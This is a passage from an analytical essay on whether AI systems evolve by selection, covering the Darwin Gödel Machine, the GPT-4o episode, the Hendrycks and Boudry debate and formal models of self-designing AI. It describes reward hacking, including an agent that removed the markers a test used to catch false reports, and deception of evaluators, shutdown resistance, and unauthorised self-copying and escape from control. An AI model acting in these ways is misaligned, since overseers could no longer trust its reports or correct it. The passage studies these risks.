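The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also presented in 2025, applies a similar loop to a coding agent. The agent consists of a language model and software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The model's weights never change. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The agent looks at tasks it has failed and makes an altered copy of its own software. If the copy still works, the system adds it to the archive with its test score.

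After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source programs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran two controls, which both did worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not use their new abilities to make further improvements. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on its latest version.

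The control without an archive is evidence about the shape of the fitness landscape. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, and a system that built only on its current best agent would have abandoned them. Keeping mediocre variants allowed the search to get past these low points.

Variation is strongly directed in both systems, because language models propose changes that are likely to help. But many proposals fail, so the tests still matter, as they did for the smith with fallible foresight. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* that if a test measures the wrong thing, generating more variants leads to the wrong behaviour faster, even while the scores improve. Whoever writes the test therefore has more control over the outcome than the person or model proposing the changes.

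### Training, developers and users

Training mostly changes one set of weights step by step, as a smith files one blade, rather than selecting among models so that some leave more descendants than others. Selection can occur on a smaller scale during training, among a model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may write several answers to a question, and training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

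Developers select among models. A company may train several candidates, release one and build on it later, while the others leave no descendants. On Hugging Face, thousands of developers make such choices independently, and their choices shape the models' family trees.

Users and buyers mostly influence later models indirectly. If a million people use a chatbot, the company runs many identical copies of it, but these copies, like televisions from one factory, don't produce the next model. The users' preference affects the lineage only if the company responds to it, for example by training the next model to be more like the popular one. Downloading an open model is different, because the person who downloads it can modify it and publish the result.

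The history of GPT-4o illustrates how much users' preferences can affect whether a model stays available. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some missed its conversational style, and some described losing a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company removed it again in February 2026, when OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

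Users' attachment thus kept GPT-4o in use for about six months longer. Like Dennett's stone bridge, the model succeeded by lasting, which did not by itself give it any descendants. The users had no access to the weights, so they could not keep running the model when OpenAI withdrew it. A small group's devotion was also not enough to keep it available once most people had moved on.

GPT-4o's manner may have outlasted the model itself. After the complaints, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, and later said that feedback about GPT-4o had influenced the personality of newer models. A trait that users liked could have spread through engineers' decisions, as Courtois's left-hand bell spread between cornets. Such feedback can also favour traits that serve users badly. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and partly blamed a training signal based on users'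 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### AI in human culture

AI systems also affect the evolution of human culture. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued in "Machine Culture" (2023) that they alter its variation, transmission and selection. Programs that play the board game Go have produced moves that surprised experts, and human players have since adopted some of them. Chatbots pass on knowledge that people once got from teachers or books, and recommendation algorithms influence which songs and news stories people come across.

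In "Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. They argue that it is a mistake to regard the models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view, a model that answers a question about ploughs is closer to a library than to a smith. But a model, unlike a typical library, rewords its material for each reader, and each rewording may change the content.

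Jérémy Perez and colleagues examined such changes in "When LLMs Play the Telephone Game" (2025). They gave a text to a language model, passed each model's version to the next, and measured how positive, toxic, difficult and long the text was at each step. Small biases accumulated, and texts that started out different often drifted towards similar values on these measures. The drift was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, such as a request to continue a story, than when they were constrained. The values that the texts drifted towards are cultural attractors in Sperber's sense, except that the models' training shapes them instead of human memory.

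The chains contained no people, who might have corrected a text, ignored it or preferred the original. Brinkmann and colleagues included people in another experiment, published in 2025, and found that strategies discovered by a machine could persist among human learners after the machine was gone, provided that people were unlikely to find them alone, could learn them and clearly benefited from them. Machines can therefore add lasting variants to human culture, at least for problems where success is easy to recognise.

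Texts that people write with a model's help may become training data for later models. A turn of phrase could therefore pass from one company's model to its users and then to another company's model, even if neither model was derived from the other.

### Which conditions AI systems meet

| Condition | Evidence | Who controls it now |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Models differ in weights, data and design | Developers, with growing help from language models |
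| Heredity | Fine-tuning starts from an exact copy, and some traits also pass through outputs | Whoever holds the weights; developers can miss what passes through outputs |
| Fitness differences | Some models have many descendants and most have none | Developers, who respond to tests, costs and users |

Open models on Hugging Face probably meet the minimum conditions for evolution by selection. The evidence is weakest on why some models have more descendants than others. A model may have many because it performs well, because a famous company published it, or because it was the first of its size, and the family trees do not show which explanation is right. Researchers could compare models of similar size and publicity that were released at the same time, and check whether those with a particular trait had more direct descendants.

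A few companies control both the copying of closed models and the choice of what to build next. They resemble animal breeders, so the current process is mostly domesticated evolution. But a breeder who chooses dogs for their coats may also be breeding for bad hips, and companies that choose models by test scores or user ratings could likewise select traits they did not intend.

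## Whether selection would make AI systems selfish

Some people fear that selection would make AI systems selfish without anyone intending it. Hendrycks (2023), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives the best-known argument for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a thing to spread its own information, often at others' expense. For example, a male lion often kills other males' cubs, which makes their mother ready to mate sooner, so he has more cubs of his own. The lion knows nothing about genes, and an AI system could likewise be selfish in this sense without wanting anything.

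### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armies compete, and those that use the most effective AI systems gain ground on the others.
2. To keep up, they let AI systems make more decisions and check the results less.
3. AI systems differ from one another, resemble earlier ones and spread at different rates, so they evolve by selection.
4. Some traits that help an AI system spread are bad for people, such as deceiving its users, gaining power and being hard to switch off.
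5. Animals sometimes evolve to help relatives or others who return the favour, but AI systems far more capable than people would have little such reason to help them.
6. Some developers may build AI systems that put people first, but other developers' less altruistic systems will outcompete them.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

AI systems could become selfish without anyone intending it. Hendrycks imagines companies using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the looser rule can do everything the stricter one can, and can also take some actions that are profitable but illegal.

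Even a small advantage can make a rare trait common. Suppose 1% of the sales agents in an industry follow the looser rule, and at every update companies make 2% more copies of each of these than of the others. After about 232 updates, half of the agents will follow the looser rule. That takes four and a half years with weekly updates and less than eight months with daily ones. But if inspectors find and delete 3% of the looser agents at every update, those agents multiply more slowly than the others (1.02 × 0.97 is about 0.99) and gradually disappear. The argument therefore holds only if competition weakens enforcement as well as rewarding rule-breaking.

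Hendrycks looks for evidence of weakening safety in the history of AI. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its decisions are much harder to explain. Language models have picked up abilities their developers did not plan, and users soon got ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb. Developers have given up transparency for performance. But AlphaZero's approach spread because it worked better, not because AlphaZero deceived anyone or was hard to switch off. GPT-4o fits the argument better, because users' attachment to it delayed its withdrawal.

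The definition of selfishness is also very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also calls systems selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AI. By this standard, a plough that puts people with spades out of work is selfish. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will have no motivation to cooperate with people, but this claim about motives does not follow from the fact that a system spreads at some people's expense.

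### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

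Boudry and Friederich place AI some way from the Darwinian corner of Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian space, because developers borrow ideas from rival models, redesign systems from scratch and have some idea which changes will work. Most of these differences affect how well selection can build complex designs, and have little to do with whether the designs are selfish. That depends mostly on who or what does the selecting, as they recognise. Even if all variation among dogs were random, dogs that bit their owners would leave few puppies as long as the owners decided which dogs to breed.

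In their terms, evolution is domesticated if people control reproduction and feral if AI systems copy themselves and compete without that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most of them choose their own mates. Today's AI models are still mostly domesticated, and companies have reasons to reject models that deceive or disobey their customers.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI weapons for deadliness. An AI system might also escape human control and design its own successors. Boudry and Friederich argue that this would not be blind selection, because the system would be following a plan, and that there is therefore no special reason to expect selfishness. The system could still harm people if its plan were bad for them.

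Competition could also leave companies with little choice about what to breed. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines had to persuade passengers that flying was safe, and the security failures exposed after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition does not always erode safety. But plane crashes are easy to see, kill the airline's own customers and lead to investigations, while an AI system may harm people who never bought it and who cannot tell what went wrong. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a nuclear reactor and that its developers understand it less well.

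### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, as posted by The Living Library, several developments are pushing AI in this direction, including evolutionary searches for better prompts and models, and agents that reward or deploy themselves.

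Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which success depends on whatever helps a system multiply in its surroundings. The two scenarios correspond to domesticated and feral evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry welcomes the distinction and quotes their paper at length, but disputes much of the rest of it.

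The three researchers find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Breeders mostly selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which made little difference to how easy the animals were to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people have kept control of other species largely by being cleverer than them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced the paper, warns that selecting for cognitive capacity may therefore weaken human control of AI.

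Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is a good counterexample to the idea that ability alone produces a desire to escape. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they are weak evidence about agents that can write software, send messages and spend money.

The two sides also disagree about models that anyone can copy and modify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the evolution of these models looks more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but online platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals versions that are good at attacking computers. Boudry compares the people and companies who adapt the models to the thousands of medieval farmers who bred crops without a central plan. Since these adapters want different things, he expects them to pull AI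 in many directions instead of towards one selfish type. If criminals breed harmful AI, he attributes the harm to their intentions, as he does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

This is a good answer to the claim that open copying already amounts to feral evolution, but it is less reassuring about the consequences. The fact that a person did the breeding does not make the criminals' victims any safer. Breeders with different aims may also favour the same trait without intending to. For instance, users may keep an AI system for longer if they depend on it for their work, whatever that work is, so their choices could all favour systems that make users dependent.

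### Lessons from digital evolution

Experiments with self-copying programs show what can evolve when nobody chooses which programs survive. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copied themselves in a computer's memory and competed for space and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long. The system introduced random errors and removed old or faulty programs when the memory filled up, but Ray gave the programs no task.

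Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying instructions and used those of neighbouring programs. If copying time is proportional to length, such a parasite can make 16 copies in the time an 80-instruction host takes to make 9. Parasites could not take over completely because they needed hosts to reproduce. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others became hyperparasites, which captured the processing time of parasites that tried to use them. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard selfish behaviour as the default in an ecosystem.

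Defences may never get rid of parasites for good. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a model in which the copying program itself evolves. New parasites arise whenever a mutation deletes part of a replicator's program and leaves the replicator unable to copy itself. These parasites inherit other features from the replicators, so they may get past defences that rely on recognising a program's own kind.

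None of these programs wanted to exploit its neighbours, so Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce selfish behaviour without selfish aims. It is weaker evidence that feral AI would turn against people, because Tierra's parasites exploited only other programs, inside a sealed environment.

Digital evolution can go wrong in a different way when people do choose the winners. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes programs that a system called GenProg evolved to score well on tests. One program deleted the target file, after which the test gave every program a perfect score. When another test limited processor use, GenProg produced a program that slept forever and used no processor time. These programs did well because the people who wrote the tests had measured the wrong thing, not because the programs were parasites.

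In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala (2026) found that the tasks in a simulated environment affected how programs copied themselves, and that self-copying changed how the population came to solve the tasks. A feral AI population might similarly keep doing useful work if that helped it obtain computing power.

### When control selects for escape

Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria by killing the others. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the same problem with evolving AI, because any control that is not completely effective will favour the systems best able to get round it.

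Suppose feral AI programs multiply tenfold every week. At the end of each week, defenders delete 99% of the ordinary programs but only half of a rare kind that hides better.

| Week | Ordinary programs | Programs that hide better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50 | 100,050 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 10,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| 4 | 100 | 6,250 | 6,350 |
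| 5 | 10 | 31,250 | 31,260 |

After three weeks the population has fallen by 99.8%, but most of the remaining programs are now good at hiding, and the total starts to rise.

However, control can succeed without being perfect. If the defenders deleted 95% of the programs that hide better, even those programs would halve in number every week and eventually die out. Their share of the population would still rise, so selection would favour escape until then. Doctors eradicated smallpox in much the same way, with a vaccine that did not protect everyone. Selection would also not occur if all the programs were identical.

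Boudry accepts that people would probably find it very hard to eliminate feral AI. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, and he thinks obedient AI systems could help to hunt down feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison is most convincing while AI systems need people to run power stations and replace broken computers, because a parasite that can live without its host has less to lose by killing it.

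### What tests can miss

The argument continued in July 2026, when the same journal printed a letter from Boudry. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry defended their paper in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry responded with *What Does AI Want?* on his website. Both sides agree that uncontrolled replication would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how close feral evolution is and whether training can produce self-serving behaviour without it.

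Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their visible behaviour, as a breeder judges a dog. Tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare disasters. Suppose an AI system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks on average. A test of 10,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of finding no disasters, but if a million people each gave the system one task a day, it would cause about ten disasters a day. Developers would need about 300,000 tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000.

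Boudry replies that breeders chose dogs by their visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. People can therefore domesticate things they do not understand. But he accepts that this carries risks, and his paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. This example supports Müller and colleagues' point about hidden failures, and a company can distribute a faulty AI model much faster than farmers can spread a poisonous potato variety.

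### Deception without a stake in survival

Boudry thinks current language models do not really deceive anyone. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings does not know it is deceiving predators, but the genes for the patterns spread because the deception works. Boudry thinks a language model's future spread does not depend in this way on how well it deceives people. On his account, a model trained on human writing produces deceptive text when the context calls for it, just as it declares its love in a romantic story. He adds that AI companies retrain models that seem deceptive, so deception currently reduces a model's chances of being copied.

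Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. A system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies of itself that differ and pass on their differences. Deception that came from training could therefore lead to feral evolution.

Their argument works even if Boudry is right about what deception means. Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has completed a security check, and its supervisor gives it access to more computers. The agent has that access whether or not it had any stake in getting it. Boudry concedes that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. His argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that a model's false statements all serve one hidden aim, such as survival. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to study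 the model's behaviour across many situations.

Boudry may also underestimate how much feedback there is. User ratings seem to have made GPT-4o more flattering, and a company may build its next model on the one that users liked best. Retraining can also fail to remove deception that nobody notices. Boudry and Friederich reply that in a properly Darwinian process, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers managing to select against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect that.

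They also suspect that the argument from deception is circular. A system that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a sound objection to selection as the original cause, but selfishness could have another source. Almost any task is easier to complete if nobody switches the system off, so a system trained to complete tasks might resist shutdown for that reason alone. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It does not depend on evolution, and Boudry considers it weak and speculative. If it is right, domesticated AI systems could behave selfishly without descending from feral ones.

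### Escape is not reproduction

Müller and colleagues suggest that feral evolution may be close, citing tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or without authorisation. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that some of its agents had gone beyond the limits of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

An AI system can escape without reproducing, and it can evolve without escaping.

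| Case | Outside its intended limits? | Makes copies of itself? | Do the copies differ in ways that they pass on and that affect copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company's computer | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| A program spreads exact copies of itself without permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tierra | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feral AI evolution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* similarly argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it. An AI system that only improves itself has not replicated. Müller and colleagues claim only that the self-copying they cite makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible, not that it resulted from evolution.

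AI systems may lack the variation that selection requires. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so random errors would produce very little variation, and most computer viruses do not vary for the same reason. But AI agents can rewrite their own software and pass on the changes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe such systems as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, while Boudry points out that human benchmarks still determined which agents did well. Heritable self-modification and unauthorised copying have both occurred in some form, but neither side cites a case that combines them outside human control.

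In their April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for many millions of years, whereas people have domesticated AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people already knew how new diseases could jump from animals to humans and could have restricted those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, since many experts had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

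His point about time is weaker for AI than for viruses, because selection depends on the number of generations, not years. AI systems that reproduced once an hour would pass through 10,000 generations in about fourteen months, though they would still need computing power for all those copies.

Feral animals show how much a population's starting point can matter. About 60 horses arrived on Sable Island, off the coast of Canada, in 1760. Gamborg, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *What do we owe feral animals?*, report that after more than 50 generations the horses' descendants differ genetically from the original breeds, and that nobody has managed them for over 60 years. *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, although many have become feral. An escaped AI system would likewise start with the traits its developers had selected,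 perhaps including obedience. It would also depend on other people's computers and electricity, whereas the horses can live on grass.

Müller and colleagues think uncertainty about timing is a reason to act early. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that this principle often leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. He blames it for deaths from air pollution in places that burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. But he also takes seriously the case for applying it when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. His disagreement about timing therefore matters less for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents than for broader restrictions on AI development. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*,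 suggest that regulators should measure each AI deployment's capacity to evolve instead of relying on a general distinction between breeders and ecosystems.

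## Models of AI systems that design their successors

AI systems now help build AI. AlphaEvolve sped up some of Gemini's training, and Lo and Zhao describe a newer research agent, AIDE², that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results. Such searches could become very large. In September 2026, OpenAI said that roughly 10,000 agents, working at once and sharing what they found, had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. The agents spent another 17 hours formalising and checking the proof. These are the company's own figures, and the agents were doing mathematics, but a company could organise a search for better AI designs in the same way.

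Two mathematical models from 2026 describe what might happen if AI systems designed their successors for many generations. Neither is based on measurements of real AI systems, so the reliability of their results depends on their assumptions.

### A tree of designs

Biologists usually treat mutations as small random steps that later mutations can reverse. Harris thinks this describes AI poorly, because a system may design a successor that has little in common with it. He replaces mutation with an infinite tree. Each point is a program, with branches to the successors it might propose, each with its own probability.

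A program and the computer it runs on determine which successors it proposes. People determine its fitness, which here means how much computing power they give to its descendants. If a program has a fitness of 2 and is equally likely to propose either of two successors, each successor gets as much computing power as the parent had.

A program can have high fitness and still leave a poor line of descendants. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, the factor by which all of a program's descendants together grow per generation in the long run. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total computing power of program $n$'s descendants after $s$ generations, starting from one unit, its lineage exponent is

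$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}.$$

This is a geometric mean, so a line that alternately doubles and halves has an exponent of 1.

Suppose people start with two designs and give 100 units of computing power to each. Design A impresses them and has a fitness of 4, but it is bad at designing successors, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Design B has a fitness of only 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5.

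| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 80% | 1.18 |
| 6 | 644 | 759 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 10 | 943 | 3,844 | 20% | 1.42 |
| 20 | 2,446 | 221,684 | 1% | 1.50 |

The lineage exponents are 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's line takes over despite A's early success. Computing power could not grow like this for long, but the outcome depends only on the lines' shares.

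The fittest type can also lose in biology, because blind mutation spoils its offspring. Harris pictures fitness as a landscape with peaks. If organisms vary in two traits, the long-run growth factor of a population living on a peak of height $f_{\max}$ is

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\,\frac{2}{2+\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\nu}},$$

where $\nu$ is the squared width of mutation divided by the squared width of the peak. A narrow peak has a large $\nu$, because a typical mutation carries offspring a long way down its side. A peak of height 1.0 with $\nu = 1$ gives a growth factor of 0.38, while a peak of height 0.6 with $\nu = 0.1$ gives 0.44. The lower, broader peak therefore wins. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

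A broad fitness peak protects organisms whose offspring vary at random. It would matter less for an AI system that could foresee which changes would fail. The success of that system's line would depend more on how well it designs its successors, as in the example of A and B.

### Why fitness need not rise

The average fitness in the table falls from 2.5 to 1.18 in one generation and never rises above 1.5 again. In the Price equation, selection for A adds 0.9 in the first generation, but the differences between parents and offspring subtract 2.22. A's poor designs lower the average by 2.32, and B's good designs raise it by 0.10. If all offspring were exact copies of their parents, these differences would be zero and average fitness could not fall. The British biologist Ronald Fisher proved a version of this result in 1930.

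Harris also gives a simpler case, a single chain of programs in which each program designs a worse successor. Nothing in the model prevents fitness from falling towards zero. A real developer would presumably notice the decline and go back to an earlier program, and Harris's main theorem shows what such a safeguard can achieve.

He calls the safeguard $\eta$-locking. Every program must propose a locked copy of itself with at least a fixed probability, $\eta$. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and proposes only further locked copies. If fitness also has a finite ceiling, the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

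Suppose $\eta$ is 10% in the example. A's first 400 units of descendants now include 40 units of locked copies, which keep A's fitness of 4 and quadruple every generation. The locked copies make up about half of the population by generation 3 and 91% by generation 5, and average fitness rises towards 4.

Under a weaker safeguard, where each program has a probability $\eta$ of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself, Harris can guarantee only that the long-run growth factor will be at least $\eta$ times the highest reachable fitness. Here that is 10% of 4, or 0.4, so the population could shrink by more than half every generation. Average fitness may also fluctuate indefinitely.

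It is easy to copy software exactly, but harder to keep the copy's fitness the same. Most of GPT-4o's users left, which required no change to its weights, and OpenAI then withdrew it. Harris's model leaves this out because it gives each program a fixed fitness that does not depend on changing tasks or tastes. Another drawback of locking is that, in the long run, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which design nothing new.

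Without the ceiling on fitness, a new program can be so successful that its descendants far outnumber the old locked copies, even if many of those descendants are useless. Failures can then repeatedly make up a large share of the population while average fitness reaches ever higher values. Even with a ceiling, convergence offers little protection if a single bad program could cause a disaster, because a tiny share of a large population may still include one.

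The tree is a strong simplification because it excludes merging two models or borrowing part of a rival's design, both of which are common in AI. Harris also leaves out communication between systems, and his programs cannot respond to other programs or to people by changing how they design successors.

### Rewarding apparent quality

People give computing power to the systems they think are good, and a system can raise their opinion of it by being useful or by misleading its evaluators. Harris models this by adding the two effects. Suppose two equally useful designs each have a fitness of 1.2, and one also deceives its evaluators, which adds 0.1. If both lines start at the same size and pass on their traits unchanged, the deceptive line grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation and the honest line by 1.2. After 30 generations, the deceptive line is 11 times as large as the honest one.

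Harris proves a more general result for programs in which any reachable level of capability can occur with any reachable level of deception. The programs with the highest total fitness then have the most of both. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, the population converges to the maximum of each. Selection for capability does not remove deception, because deception also makes capable programs fitter.

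Capability and deception may be linked in practice. Systems that are better at reasoning may also be better at deceiving, which would make the problem worse. Deception might instead take effort away from useful work. If the deceptive design in the example had earned only 1.15 for usefulness, its total of 1.25 would still have beaten the honest design's 1.2, and selection would have made the population less useful.

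The proof assumes that deception increases fitness. If developers caught deceptive systems often enough, deception would reduce fitness, and selection in the same model would act against it. The proof therefore cannot settle the dispute between Boudry, who thinks deception currently reduces an AI system's chances of being copied, and Müller and colleagues, because the answer depends on how often evaluators catch deception.

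Harris suggests that automated measures of performance might remove the advantage of deceiving human judges. He accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in an automated test. Lo and Zhao recount one case in which an agent descended from the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false reports of tool use.

### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao ask how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes. They use lost growth to measure how badly a behaviour suits an environment.

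Suppose copies of a software agent maintain companies' computers. In each round, an update comes out, and some copies install it at once while others test it first. In 70% of rounds the update is sound, and customers keep only the fast copies. In the other 30% it is faulty, and they keep only the careful ones. Each copy that customers keep produces $m$ copies for the next round.

If every copy installed updates at once, the first faulty update would wipe out the whole lineage. Let $p$ be the probability that an update is sound and $f$ the share of copies that install it at once. The lineage grows by a factor of $mf$ after a sound update and $m(1-f)$ after a faulty one, so its average logarithmic growth is

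$$I(f)=\ln m+p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

This is greatest when $f=p$, that is, when 70% of the copies install at once. Growth regret is the amount by which any other behaviour falls short of this maximum:

$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

If half the copies install at once, growth regret is $0.7\ln 1.4+0.3\ln 0.6$, or about 0.082. The lineage then falls behind the best possible one by about 8% per generation on average, and after 28 generations it is typically a tenth as large.

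The result depends on all the copies facing the same update. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that if each copy faced its own independent risk, the lineage would grow fastest when every copy chose the action that succeeds more often. Copies of one AI model share weights and often infrastructure, so it is reasonable to assume a common risk for some failures, but not for everyday differences between customers.

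### Selection, learning and search

In Lo and Zhao's model, the environment suddenly changes and most of the population is left with the old behaviour. A few individuals already have the new best one. The population can then adapt in three ways:

- Under selection alone, behaviours stay fixed, and the few well-adapted individuals gradually outgrow the others.
- Under inherited learning, the badly adapted lineage also closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one in every generation, and passes on the improvement.
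- Under self-directed search, the badly adapted lineage first produces several variants of itself. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns as before.

Let $\Delta$ be the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. In the long run, selection alone reduces the logarithm of growth regret by $2\Delta$ per generation, and inherited learning reduces it by $-2\ln(1-\lambda)$. Learning is therefore faster than selection if

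$$\lambda > 1-e^{-\Delta}.$$

When this condition holds, search is fastest, followed by learning and then selection alone. If the environment changes so that the best behaviour moves from 0.5 to 0.7, $\Delta$ is 0.082, and learning has to close more than 7.9% of the remaining gap per generation to meet the condition. Search is always faster than learning alone because it adds further improvements.

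Lo and Zhao simulated a change in the best behaviour from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in 10,000 already adapted. Learning closed 10% of the gap per generation, and a single variant could close up to half of the gap. Removing 99% of the growth regret took 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning, and about six with learning and one variant per generation.

When learning closed only 1% of the gap per generation, the same improvement took 223 generations, longer than with no learning. Slow learning makes the badly adapted lineage more like the well-adapted one, which weakens selection, but it does not bring the population quickly to the best behaviour. The ranking of the three processes therefore does not show that more intelligent adaptation is always faster.

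Each extra variant helps less than the one before. Producing five variants per generation reduced the time from about six generations to 4.1, and producing twenty reduced it only to about 3.7, because no variant could close more than half of the gap. Producing as many variants as possible would still give the fastest adaptation. If each variant took a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, a system would use the fewest resources by producing nine variants per generation on the easiest problems, but only three on problems where a variant could close at most a fifth of the gap.

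In the main model, every variant moves towards the best behaviour, and the evaluator always picks the one that gets closest. Real proposals often make things worse and real evaluators make mistakes, so these figures overstate how well search would work in a laboratory. On the other hand, learning and search never become more effective from one generation to the next, so the model leaves out the feedback people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when only its original agent could make changes, which suggests that this feedback can matter.

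### Getting faster at the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. In the software example, suppose the evaluator's tests contain too few faulty updates, so that installing 90% of updates immediately scores best on the tests, although 70% is best in reality. The lineage starts by installing 50% immediately.

| Share of copies that install at once | Growth regret according to the evaluator | True growth regret |
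|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.368 | 0.082 |
| 70% | 0.116 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.154 |

By the evaluator's measure, the lineage improves throughout. It actually improves only until it reaches 70%, then gets worse and ends up with almost twice the regret it started with. Lo and Zhao prove that the lineage approaches the wrong target at the same rate as it would have approached the right one. Producing more variants per generation only makes it reach the wrong target sooner.

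Selection can eventually correct the mistake if some other lineage has kept the right behaviour and growth depends on real results. If the well-adapted lineage started as one individual in 10,000, it would need about 60 generations to become as large as one that installed 90% of updates at once. It would need more than 9,000 generations to catch up with one that installed 72%, because a smaller error reduces growth less and so takes selection longer to remove. If every developer used the same faulty test, there might be no well-adapted lineage left to take over.

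### When selection favours helping people

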